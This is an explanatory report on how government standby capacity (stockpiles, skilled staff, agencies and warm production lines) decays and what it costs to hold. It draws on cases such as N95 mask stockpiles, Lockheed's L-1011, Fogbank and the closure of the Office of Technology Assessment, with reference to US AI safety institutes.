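# Standby government capacity between crises: how it decays, what it costs to hold, and what this means for AI safety institutes

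## What is standby capacity, and what does it cost to hold?

Standby capacity is what a government keeps mainly for a need that has not yet arisen. It can be a stock of goods, a group of trained staff, an organisation or a production line. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists medical equipment and petroleum among the reserves that the United States keeps for supply shocks. Other examples are an office that plans for pandemics and a vaccine factory that a health ministry pays to stay open between outbreaks. A government pays for this capacity every year before a crisis so that it can surge, meaning rapidly increase output or activity, when the crisis comes.

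People now ask the same question about AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. One reason is that their skills could be needed at short notice in a crisis. Another is the state of the American institute, which has $10 million a year, no permanent head and a string of departures, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the institute in law and authorise its funding, but the law would not itself provide any money.

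### Four forms

Hospital planners divide surge capacity into staff, "stuff" (supplies), space and systems, a scheme that *Beyond Resource Expansion*, a 2026 paper on hospitals, traces to the researchers Barbisch and Koenig. Governments preparing for a wider range of emergencies need a slightly different list, because they often have to get goods made as well as find beds for patients. The four forms of standby capacity considered here are stocks, skilled people, organisations with authority and contacts, and production lines.

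Stocks are the easiest kind of standby capacity to see and count. The Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of emergency medicines and supplies, contains antibiotics, vaccines, ventilators and nerve-agent antidotes, and many of these products have no commercial market.

Skilled work, unlike supplies, cannot be stockpiled. *Resilience in keeping the balance between demand and capacity*, a study of a Swedish hospital during COVID-19, makes this point about health care, where a hospital cannot save today's unused nursing hours for next month. A government that wants an expert available in a crisis must either pay that expert in quiet years too or trust that it can hire one quickly.

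An organisation gives the people inside it legal authority, a budget line, working procedures and a set of relationships. *A Multisite Investigation of Areas for Improvement in COVID-19 Surge Capacity Management* classes legal precedents, financing rules and agreements between institutions as "systems", and notes that these are harder to observe or measure than staff and supplies. They still matter. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2016), the stockpile's director, Greg Burel, judged that in the 2014 Ebola outbreak the experience of agencies and commercial suppliers working together had been worth more than the supplies bought.

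Production lines are the capacity to make more of a product, and they include machines, the workers who run them, and their suppliers. A government can pay to keep a production line "warm", which means running it at low volume or keeping it staffed and maintained so that output can rise quickly.

The four forms depend on one another. *The SHARE-HRS 4S2 Model of Surge Capacity* reports a formula from Kelen and McCarthy in which surge capacity is the product of staff, supplies, space and systems, divided by the product of the event, the influx of patients and the demand for resources. Multiplying the first four implies that if any of the four is zero, surge capacity is zero, however large the others are, though nobody can measure "systems" in units that would make this a real calculation. The stockpile's warehouses show why the implication is plausible. According to DomPrep, they hold about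 900 separate line items, many packed in special kits that the stockpile's own specialists designed. To use these supplies, somebody has to know what is in the kits and where to send them.

### Three ways of losing it

Atrophy is the loss of usable capacity through lack of use or upkeep, without any decision to abolish it. Medicines expire, and trained staff get out of practice. Capacity can also atrophy for purely legal reasons, as with N95 masks, which are disposable respirators that filter fine particles. *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz, 2025) describes research by NIOSH, the US agency that approves respirators, on stockpiled masks between five and twelve years old. The research found that 98% of the sample still met the agency's performance requirements. But masks lose their approval once they pass the manufacturer's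 stated shelf life, and employers then cannot issue them where workplace rules require approved ones. Regulators can lift this restriction for hospitals during a declared emergency, but at other times a stockpile can be legally unusable even though most of its masks still work.

Standby capacity can also shrink when a government uses it as intended but doesn't replace it. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile sent out 85.1 million N95 masks, according to the National Academies summary. Such a release leaves the stockpile smaller for the next crisis if nobody pays to replace the masks.

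A legislature, a minister or an agency head can also deliberately cut capacity or eliminate it. Cuts are much easier to study than atrophy because they have a date and usually a public argument about them.

These kinds of loss can overlap. A finance ministry that trims a stockpile's upkeep budget has made a decision, but the result is atrophy. A government that doesn't refill a stock may have chosen to shrink it or may never have got around to refilling it. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Regular upkeep and practice protect against atrophy, but they can't replace stock used in the last crisis or save an office whose funding a legislature has voted to end.

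### The parts of the bill

The holding cost of standby capacity is the yearly cost of keeping it usable. Storage is one part of that cost, and for many goods it is small. In *Economic Retention in the Department of Defense*, Pouy, Kim and colleagues (2007) studied a military inventory worth more than $85 billion, mostly spare parts for weapons, and put the average cost of storage at under 1% of the inventory's value. Burel, speaking of his own programme, gave a comparable figure for medical supplies of less than two cents for each dollar of product the stockpile managed.

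Most of the list is upkeep. The *Inventory Overview* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, includes quality checks on all products, a full annual inventory, rotation of medicines before they expire, inspection of storage conditions and security, and training and exercises. Some of these tasks save money elsewhere. Under a federal programme, regulators test ageing medicines and can extend their expiry dates, typically by 12 to 24 months the first time. Upkeep can also reduce readiness. The stockpile used to relabel every product with an extended expiry date, but stopped in 2012, partly because relabelling was slow and costly and nobody could ship the goods during the process.

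Holding anything perishable means paying to replace it as well as to maintain it. For people and organisations, the main cost is salaries, along with the training that keeps skills current. For a production line, the main cost is placing orders that nobody urgently needs, or paying a fee to keep the line ready.

The last part of the holding cost is opportunity cost, the other uses of the money that a government gives up. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, the US health department put three-quarters of its spending on emergency medical products, excluding COVID-19 money, into supplies against two threats, smallpox and anthrax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile*. Over the same years, the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the stockpile held most of the types of product its reviews recommended, but often not in the recommended quantities.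 Officials blamed budget limits. Holding costs therefore compete with each other as well as with the rest of the budget. The smallpox and anthrax money may still have been well spent, since those products may have no other buyer.

### A hundred million masks

Replacement can come to dominate the cost of holding a stockpile. Suppose a government buys 100 million N95 masks in an emergency, at $1 each, with a shelf life of five years. Both assumptions are realistic. Moore and colleagues give five years as the shelf life of many disposable respirators, and 3M's *Get the Facts. N95 Respirator Pricing* (2020) gives US list prices of $0.63 to $3.40 a mask.

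To keep 100 million usable masks on the shelves, the government must on average replace a fifth of them each year:

annual replacement cost = number of masks × price ÷ shelf life = 100 million × $1 ÷ 5 = $20 million

Storage at 1% or 2% of the stock's value would add $1 million or $2 million a year to the $20 million replacement bill. The true share is probably higher, because masks are bulky and cheap compared with aircraft parts, but even at 10%, storage would cost half as much as replacement. Price and shelf life affect the total much more. At 3M's lowest list price, the replacement bill falls to $12.6 million a year, and at the highest it rises to $68 million. If the masks kept their approval for ten years instead of five, the bill at $1 each would halve.

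A stock bought with emergency money has a permanent replacement cost. Maintaining it for twenty years takes four complete purchases, and the emergency money covers only the first.

The replacement cost is easy to miss because masks bought together expire together. The $20 million is an annual average, and a government that doesn't spread out its replacements will pay nothing for several years and then $100 million at once. By then, the officials who bought the masks may have moved on. The usual solution is rotation. Each year the government buys 20 million new masks and passes its oldest 20 million to hospitals that would have bought that model anyway. Moore and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement with local medical centres. If the hospitals pay for the masks, the government recovers part of the cost. Rotation works only for goods with an ordinary market, which rules out most nerve-agent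 antidotes.

The U.S. Code now requires the health department to report whether each addition to the stockpile replaces an expiring product, and how additions compare with earlier budget plans, including expected life-cycle costs. This gives legislators advance notice of the costs, but they must pass another law to pay for them.

### Existing in law without money

Two kinds of law govern most standby capacity in the United States. An authorisation permits a body or programme to exist and sets out what it may or must do. An appropriation gives it money, usually for one year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, traces the separation to rules that the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850; the Constitution requires only the appropriation.

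Appropriations and authorisations are not equally necessary. An agency can generally spend money appropriated without an authorisation, unless a procedural objection succeeds while the bill is before Congress. The Strategic National Stockpile began this way. Congress provided $51 million for stockpiling after an emergency budget request in 1998, but passed the first law specifically establishing the stockpile only in 2002.

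If Congress authorises an agency's work but does not fund it, the agency has duties it cannot carry out. It may not use money that Congress provided for something else unless a law allows the transfer. Saturno explains that the duties remain in force, because merely failing to provide enough money does not repeal them. Congress can deliberately withhold money to stop an agency from doing what the law still requires.

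The two also differ in how long they last. Authorisations can be permanent, and GAO's *Authorizations and Appropriations* found that every cabinet-level agency it examined had a permanent one. The Department of Agriculture's dates from 1862. Appropriations come up for decision every year, so a capacity that might be needed once in twenty years has to get through about twenty funding decisions before anyone sees it work.

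The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, shows that an agency can have legal authority without funding. It is an advisory body rather than an emergency one, but the mechanism is the same. Congress created it in 1964 but gave it no appropriation until 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Administrative Conference of the United States* (2010). It then issued nearly 200 recommendations before losing its funding in 1995, the same year Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment. Congress never repealed the 1964 act. The agency's own history records that Congress reauthorised it in 2004 and 2008 and approved money in 2009, and that it was formally re-established in March 2010, when the Senate confirmed a chairman. *An Informal Legislative History* (2015) says the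 conference did not exist for nearly fifteen of its first fifty years.

The surviving statute helped because supporters did not have to design an agency from nothing, but no staff remained. About six years passed between the first reauthorisation and the reopening, and most of that time was spent waiting for money. Rebuild time, the time from deciding to restore lost capacity until it works again, can therefore be long even when the statute survives.

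### Idle capacity and capacity with a day job

Some standby capacity, such as a sealed crate of antidotes, sits idle until a crisis. Other capacity is used every day and can expand in a crisis, such as a factory that normally sells masks to builders and hospitals. The difference affects who pays for the capacity, how well it holds up over time, and how much of it is available when needed.

The American mask maker 3M is an example of the everyday kind. 3M (2020) reported that it raised N95 production to the maximum from January 2020 and, by the end of March, had doubled global output to about 100 million a month, including 35 million in the United States. No government had paid to maintain those production lines in the preceding years, because ordinary customers had done so through their purchases. Those purchases also kept the workers in practice and the suppliers in business, so the capacity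 had little chance to atrophy.

But everyday capacity is already in use when a crisis arrives, and its usual customers want more at the same time as everyone else. Once existing machines are running at their limit, increasing output requires building more. 3M says it eventually raised its American capacity from 22 million masks a month before COVID-19 to more than 95 million, but this took four new production lines and some government money.

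Idle stock is faster but finite. The Strategic National Stockpile designed its original emergency packages to reach any point in the United States within 12 hours of a decision to send them. The 100 million masks in the example above equal just under three months of 3M's American output at the March 2020 rate. A stock of that size can cover the first weeks while factories increase output, but it cannot supply a long pandemic.

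Many arrangements fall between the two. Rotating masks through hospitals gives an idle stock some everyday use, and a warm production line makes a little in normal times so that it can make a lot later. The distinction is harder to draw for staff, because a team with plenty of routine work looks like surge capacity whether or not it could take on more. The practical test is what work the team would stop doing in an emergency, and whether it would be allowed to stop. A laboratory whose staff must finish every routine test on schedule has very little surge capacity.

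## How does capacity decay while it is not used?

Capacity decays at different speeds in goods, people, organisations and supply chains, and only goods have a printed expiry date. That date lets a stockpile manager budget years ahead to replace medicine. Without one, a government can lose an emergency planner's skills or a factory's know-how and not notice until it needs them.

Some qualifications expire, but the expiry date can be a poor guide to whether the holder still has the skill. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, cites a test of medical students in which only 5% could still pass two years after certifying in first aid and basic life support.

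### Fading skill

The standard reference on this kind of loss is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pools the results of many earlier studies. In these studies, researchers typically trained people in a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. Arthur's team expressed each loss as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). An effect size of −1 means that the average score after the break was one that about 84% of people had beaten at the end of training.

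Tatel reprints the results by length of disuse:

| Time without practice | Number of results pooled | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 1 year | 3 | −1.27 |

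The losses are large, but they don't grow steadily with the length of the break. They appear larger after two weeks than after two months, probably because each row pools different studies of different tasks. Half the results come from breaks of a week or less, and only three come from breaks of more than a year, the range that matters most for an emergency team.

Arthur's team also found that skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, and that accuracy faded more than speed. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, likewise links greater mental demands to greater decay. It also found more decay in "closed-loop" tasks, which have a fixed sequence and a definite end, such as following a checklist to start a machine, than in continuous tasks such as steering. This is a problem for emergency work, where much of the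 training consists of fixed procedures that people rarely carry out.

Tatel used studies from the same period to estimate what Arthur's team would have found for procedural skills alone, meaning learned actions with a physical component. Accuracy had hardly changed after a week or less (−0.13 standard deviations) but had fallen by 2.51 standard deviations after more than a year, though the second figure rests on seven results. The steep early loss in the 1998 table may therefore come partly from tasks that depend on remembering facts.

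Tatel then added the many studies published since, and a journal version followed, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). It draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and treats time as a continuous variable instead of sorting it into bands. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and in speed after about 13. On these figures, a team that practises an emergency procedure once a year will have lost more than half of the accuracy it gained in training by the next exercise.

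The curve is still uncertain for long intervals because only 14 of the 493 intervals in the dissertation's main dataset were longer than a year. The studies also measure physical skills, such as inserting a breathing tube, so they can't show how fast a policy analyst or a software tester loses judgement.

### Experience as a stock that depreciates

An organisation can lose know-how even if none of its members forgets anything. This can happen when people leave, records go missing, technologies stop working or social networks decay (Argote 2013, *Organizational Forgetting*). Economists call this organisational forgetting and estimate its speed from production records, because a factory that has lost know-how needs more hours to make the same product.

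The usual model treats experience as a stock, like water in a leaking tank:

E(t) = d × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is the firm's experience at the start of month t, measured in units of its product, and q(t−1) is the number of units it made in the month before. The retention rate, d, is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If d is 1, experience equals the total number of units the firm has ever made, but if d is below 1, recent production counts for more than old production.

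A second equation links experience to cost:

hours per unit = A × E(t)^(−b)

A is the number of hours a unit takes when experience equals 1, and b measures how strongly experience reduces labour.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard applied this model to the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that swung between four and 42 a year. These swings make the case useful because when a factory produces at a steady rate, fast learning with some forgetting looks much the same in the data as slower learning with none.

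Lockheed's early aircraft followed the classic learning curve, and the 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about one-sixth as many as the first. Hours per aircraft then began to rise again, even as the total number built kept growing. A model without forgetting cannot produce that pattern. When Benkard allowed experience to depreciate, the model explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the simpler version had left unexplained.

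Benkard attributes this to changes in the workforce. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell, and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. A union agreement made the disruption worse. Workers with seniority could move into better jobs as they opened and could displace junior colleagues in a layoff, so one vacancy might put as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

Benkard's preferred estimates are 0.96 a month for d and 0.63 for b. Experience therefore falls by 4% a month, and after a year without production only 61% of it remains (0.96^12). The first aircraft built after a one-year stop then needs about 36% more labour (0.61^(−0.63) ≈ 1.36). After a two-year stop, it needs about 85% more.

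The same equation shows what a warm production line can preserve. If a factory makes q units every month for long enough, its experience settles at the level where new production exactly replaces the leak:

E = q ÷ (1 − d) = q ÷ 0.04 = 25q

A line that makes two aircraft a month settles at 50 aircraft's worth of experience, and one that makes one a month settles at 25. Halving the rate eventually raises the labour per aircraft by about 55%. Running a line slowly avoids the far greater losses of a long stop, but some of the skill built up at full production is still lost.

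Other economists think Benkard's model overstates the role of forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes a study that attributed the rising costs of another airliner, the MD-80, to shortages of labour and parts as the manufacturer increased output. When its economists applied the same approach to the L-1011, they found that forgetting played a much smaller role. They had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so the result casts doubt on Benkard's estimate but does not establish the correct one.

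### How fast did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?

There is a similar dispute about the best-known case in this literature, the Liberty ships. American yards built these standard cargo vessels in large numbers during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple reported in 1990 that the yards lost experience very quickly. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo, who puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month.

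Seventeen years later Peter Thompson went back to the original records in the US National Archives. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found rates of forgetting that were much lower and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month. The difference looks modest in monthly figures but becomes enormous over a year:

| Estimate | Share of experience kept each month | Share left after a year without production | Time to lose half |
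|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 75–85% | 3–14% | 2–4 months |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, as Hidalgo reports it | 94–97% | 48–69% | 11–23 months |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 61% | 17 months |

A yard that closed for a year would lose almost all its know-how under the first estimate, and keep between half and two-thirds of it under the second. If the true rate of loss is zero, the yard would keep everything.

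Much of the gap probably comes from what each study could control for. With archive data, Thompson could control for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will need more hours per ship even if its workers remember everything about the old one. In a model that leaves out the switch, those extra hours look like forgetting.

Benkard's results include a small example of the same bias. Midway through the L-1011 programme, Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the aircraft. Benkard estimated monthly retention at 95.2% with a model that left out this change and 96.0% with one that included it. Over a year, the difference raises the surviving share of experience from 55% to 61%.

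Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) had already found that missing data could distort estimates of learning in the shipyards. Adding records of investment in machinery and buildings changed the estimated rate of learning. The paper also found that the yards had achieved some of their higher productivity by lowering quality. Hours per ship are therefore an imperfect measure of know-how gained or lost.

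Thompson's lower range is the better starting point for planning, since it comes from richer data and includes Benkard's estimate. But neither case is much help in planning for a complete closure. Lockheed never stopped building the L-1011 during the programme, and it lost know-how while its workforce shrank and grew. A government that closes a facility and dismisses everyone may lose a large part of its know-how in the first week, which a constant monthly rate can't describe.

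### People who leave

Practice helps keep skills from fading, but it doesn't keep people from resigning. A manager choosing between refresher training and better pay needs to know whether fading skills or resignations cause the greater loss. Production records for a whole factory can't separate the two.

Ambulance records can help separate the effects of fading skill and staff turnover, because they show which paramedic treated which patient. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance calls to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Their model allowed companies to retain different shares of the experience of staff who stayed and staff who left. It also allowed a newcomer's recent experience to be worth less than a veteran's. Both fading skill and turnover caused forgetting, but turnover caused twice as much.

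Suppose, for illustration, that a company keeps 90% of the value of past experience when a paramedic stays and 70% when the paramedic leaves, perhaps because colleagues have picked up some of the leaver's methods. Of the 30 percentage points lost when a paramedic leaves, 10 would have been lost anyway as skills faded. The departure itself accounts for the other 20.

The two remedies can conflict. David and Brachet point out that flexible schedules may persuade staff to stay, while strict schedules can prevent the long gaps between calls in which skills fade. Written records help with both turnover and fading skills, since new staff can learn from them and existing staff can use them to refresh their memories.

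Ambulance work has unusually high turnover, so the two-to-one ratio won't carry over to every government office. David and Brachet also cite work from the 1980s to say that speed is more likely to fade than accuracy, but *Procedural skill retention and decay*, which draws on far more studies, finds that accuracy fades first.

### What nobody wrote down

In a small specialist group, one retirement can remove much of the total experience. Fialka's Wall Street Journal article *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* describes John Richter, a weapons designer who had retired from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Richter could claim credit for 42 warheads, when all of China had built and tested 45 by the time he retired. Younger designers could not gain the same experience because the United States had stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992.

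Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, is the best-documented case of a government trying to recover lost know-how. The government stopped making the material and closed the plant. In 2000, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, it decided to restart production to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make Fogbank.

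GAO blamed the loss of staff, but it also found that the NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process, a finding quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In its reply, the NNSA put more weight on the difficulty of starting any complex production line, but it agreed that the work was harder because many of the experienced staff had retired after the decision to close the plant.

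Better records might not have been enough. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 Los Alamos article on the recovery, traced the trouble to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The finished material needed the impurity, but the modern process removed it by cleaning the ingredient more thoroughly. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or explained it to a successor. The old plant had worked partly by luck, and its know-how existed only in its particular combination of ingredients and methods.

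The government did recover the capability. The NNSA declared the problems solved and judged the new Fogbank at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues from this that officials had exaggerated the loss. Supporters of a new generation of warheads had used the episode as evidence that the old designs could not be maintained, but the group thinks the work only needed some priority. The criticism has some merit, because people who want money for a programme have a reason to describe its decay as irreversible. But the group also accepts that the loss seriously delayed the refurbishment, and nine years passed between the decision to restart and the article announcing success.

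### Suppliers that close or move on

A factory depends on firms it does not control. Lockheed's own labour figures for the L-1011, for example, leave out the wings, tail and doors, which subcontractors built. If orders stop, a supplier with other customers can use its machines for their work, but one that makes a single specialised part for one customer may have to close. The main factory may then be unable to produce anything, even if it is fully staffed and maintained.

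This kind of loss is hard to see from the main factory because it shows up in other companies' accounts. It can also be mistaken for forgetting. The MD-80 study found that parts shortages pushed up labour costs as output rose, which, from production records alone, would look as if workers had lost skill. More training would not fix a parts shortage, so a government would do better to pay suppliers to stay or to buy critical parts in advance.

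### Obsolescence

Capacity can also lose its value without deteriorating. A well-kept machine is of little use if it makes parts for equipment nobody uses any more, and expertise in an old system may be only partly useful for its replacement.

The L-1011 data give a rough measure of how specific know-how can be. The shorter version came from the same plants and production line as the original, but Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other, and that the first shorter aircraft took roughly 25% more labour than another original would have. Benkard treats 70% as an upper limit for what might carry over between two entirely different aircraft.

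Maintenance does not stop capacity from becoming obsolete, and more practice on an old system can waste effort. Staff need experience with whatever the next emergency will involve, so someone has to keep updating the equipment and training. The speed of obsolescence varies greatly by field. A cargo ship may stay useful for decades, whereas a test for dangerous abilities in AI models may be out of date within months.

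David and Brachet note that when new technology makes old experience less valuable, a firm loses less by replacing a veteran with a newcomer. High turnover therefore does the most harm where methods change slowly and experience takes a long time to build, as in weapons design.

### Readiness on paper

Several of these losses can build up in the same place, and routine inspections may miss them. An example is the US reserve sealift fleet, a group of cargo ships that the government keeps, mostly in port with small crews, to carry tanks and other heavy equipment overseas in a war. Each ship is supposed to be able to sail within days.

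In September 2019 US Transportation Command tested that promise in an exercise called Turbo Activation, the largest of its kind up to then. It ordered 33 of the fleet's 61 ships to assemble full crews, start their engines and go to sea at short notice.

On the first day, 39 of the 61 ships (64%) counted as ready for a mission; the rest were under repair or had known faults. Of the ships that then received the order, only about 64% met the standard. The command estimated that it could have relied on about 41% of the fleet, the product of the two shares, against a target of 85%.

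Age was a large part of the problem. Many of the ships were more than 40 years old, and their hulls had slowly worn out. Some ran on steam engines, and spare parts and qualified engineers for these had become scarce because commercial shipping had largely moved to diesel.

The drop to 64% was visible without a test because crews had already reported the faults behind it. The further drop to 41% appeared only when the ships tried to sail. An exercise with a few hand-picked ships would probably have missed much of this second drop, because managers can concentrate their best crews and spare parts on the ships they expect to be tested.

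## What did Congress lose when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment?

From 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technology for the US Congress and explained it to members. Unlike the ageing reserve ships, the OTA was still working well when Congress closed it, publishing about 50 reports a year. Congress has since rebuilt part of it elsewhere.

OTA had plenty of routine work, but it was also standby capacity because Congress wanted it for questions that nobody had asked yet. The 1972 act describes the office's basic function as providing "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

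### An office for both parties

Congress created OTA because it had no independent source of technical advice. Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how committees in the 1960s relied on expert witnesses from the executive branch, who would also spend the money. In the 1972 debate, Representative Charles Mosher complained that the agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

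A board of twelve members of Congress governed the office. Each party had three members from each chamber, so winning an election did not give either party a majority on the board. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years, and the director sat on the board without a vote.

The law also limited who could request a study to committee chairs, the board, and the director after consulting the board. Chairs could forward requests from their committee's senior minority member, but ordinary members of Congress could not request a study directly. The limits were meant to protect quality and keep requests from overwhelming the office, according to the New York Times report *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995).

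A full study usually took 18 months to two years. OTA's staff hired outside specialists as contractors and convened panels of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. *In Memoriam* (Houghton 1995), a tribute by a Republican member of OTA's board, says that as many as 1,500 outsiders took part in some years. The finished report set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but OTA could not recommend one.

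OTA took a long time to earn the trust of both parties. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, deliberately stayed out of partisan fights. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence. By 1988, 16 years after OTA's founding, an Associated Press headline described it as a "nonpartisan player".

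OTA cost about $22 million in its last full year. Congress capped its staff at 143, though totals that probably include contractors are about 190. OTA published about 750 reports and papers over its lifetime and worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees each year.

### The decision to close it

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's budget. The leadership wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995). Closing OTA would account for about 11% of the cut. In March 1995 Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funds Congress, said he intended to end OTA's funding.

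Amo Houghton, the Republican in line to chair OTA's board, instead proposed an amendment to move the office's work into the Congressional Research Service, cutting 50 of 190 jobs and reducing the budget to $15 million. The House voted for the transfer, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a newsletter report from an association of social scientists. The amendment failed, according to one passage in the Congressional Research Service's history, but a Senate committee report quoted in the same history describes the House adopting it. The committee opposed the merger because it thought the move would damage the Research Service.

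On 20 July the Senate voted 54–45 to set aside Senator Ernest Hollings's amendment, which would have saved the office. House and Senate negotiators then dropped the transfer. President Clinton vetoed the first version of the spending bill, objecting that Congress was taking care of its own business first, but the same provisions later became law.

OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Most of its staff had stayed to finish what they could, and the director, Roger Herdman, expected to release 60 to 65 reports that year. Several large studies were too far from completion to finish in time, including one on protecting against weapons of mass destruction held by terrorists or small states. Congress provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure and arranged to dispose of the office's computers, library and research materials. The finished reports survived on CD-ROM. Congress never repealed the 1972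 act that authorised OTA, so it could still fund the office again without passing a new authorisation.

### Why this office?

Gibbons, by then Clinton's science adviser, blamed the closure on an anti-science mentality among some members of Congress. Some conservatives had long thought OTA was biased against them, above all on missile defence. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting President Reagan's missile-defence plan ahead of balanced analysis. Three reviewers chosen by Gibbons commended OTA's missile-defence study, although Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, said OTA had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

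Partisan hostility helps explain why the closure followed a change of party control, but it can't be the whole explanation. Heritage's paper also praised OTA's quality control, and positions in 1995 did not strictly follow party lines. Houghton, a Republican, led the defence of the office, while Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, called it "a luxury".

Critics also said the office was too slow. Robert Walker, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, complained that reports came out after Congress had written the laws they might have influenced. Herdman admitted that this sometimes happened, but said researchers would issue interim reports or testify on unfinished work when asked. At the office's busiest, OTA staff testified more than once a week. In its early years, some critics had complained instead that it produced too many short analyses. The complaint about speed was fair, but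 OTA was already trying to shorten its studies, and Congress could have ordered faster work without closing the office.

Critics in the debate mainly argued that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, praised OTA's staff but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service "can do the same thing". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, that the Research Service was busy answering members' questions, and that both were likely to face cuts of their own.

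Later events favour Inouye. Congress briefly made more use of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, then returned to its earlier level. In 1999 the Congressional Research Service broke up its science division and spread most of the analysts among other units. Its managers thought this improved coverage, but Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, thought it diluted the service's expertise. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002. Packard may have been right that other bodies could do the work, but for seven years none of them took it over.

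OTA may also have been a convenient target for a symbolic cut. Its budget was less than 1% of what Congress spent on itself, but closing it let the leadership say it had abolished an entire agency. Months before the vote, Congressional Quarterly called OTA "the sacrificial lamb of the legislative branch" and said it was "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it.

Goldman treats that last point as the main cause, arguing that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. Goldman draws on work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that scientific advice influences decisions only if decision makers trust the evidence (credibility), think the process fair (legitimacy) and find the advice relevant to a choice they face (salience). Efforts to improve one usually weaken another. In Goldman's view, OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never became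 salient.

Reporting from 1995 supports part of this. Leary reported that OTA's supporters said the new members and committee chairs knew little about an office that had been insulated from most of Congress. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons said. Only 31 members of Congress ever served on its board.

Still, OTA served dozens of committees a year, so it was not short of work, and Congress had restricted requests because it expected too many. OTA lacked a broad base of members who would miss it. The same rules that protected it from political interference also limited its contact with most of the members who would vote on its budget. This is the most convincing reason Congress chose OTA once it had decided to cut something, although nobody can tell from a single vote which argument persuaded the 54 senators.

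### What GAO rebuilt

Congress began to replace the Office of Technology Assessment in 2001, when it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot assessment. GAO used the pilot to study biometrics, such as fingerprint recognition, for border control. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a dedicated centre. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, with a gap of more than five years after the third.

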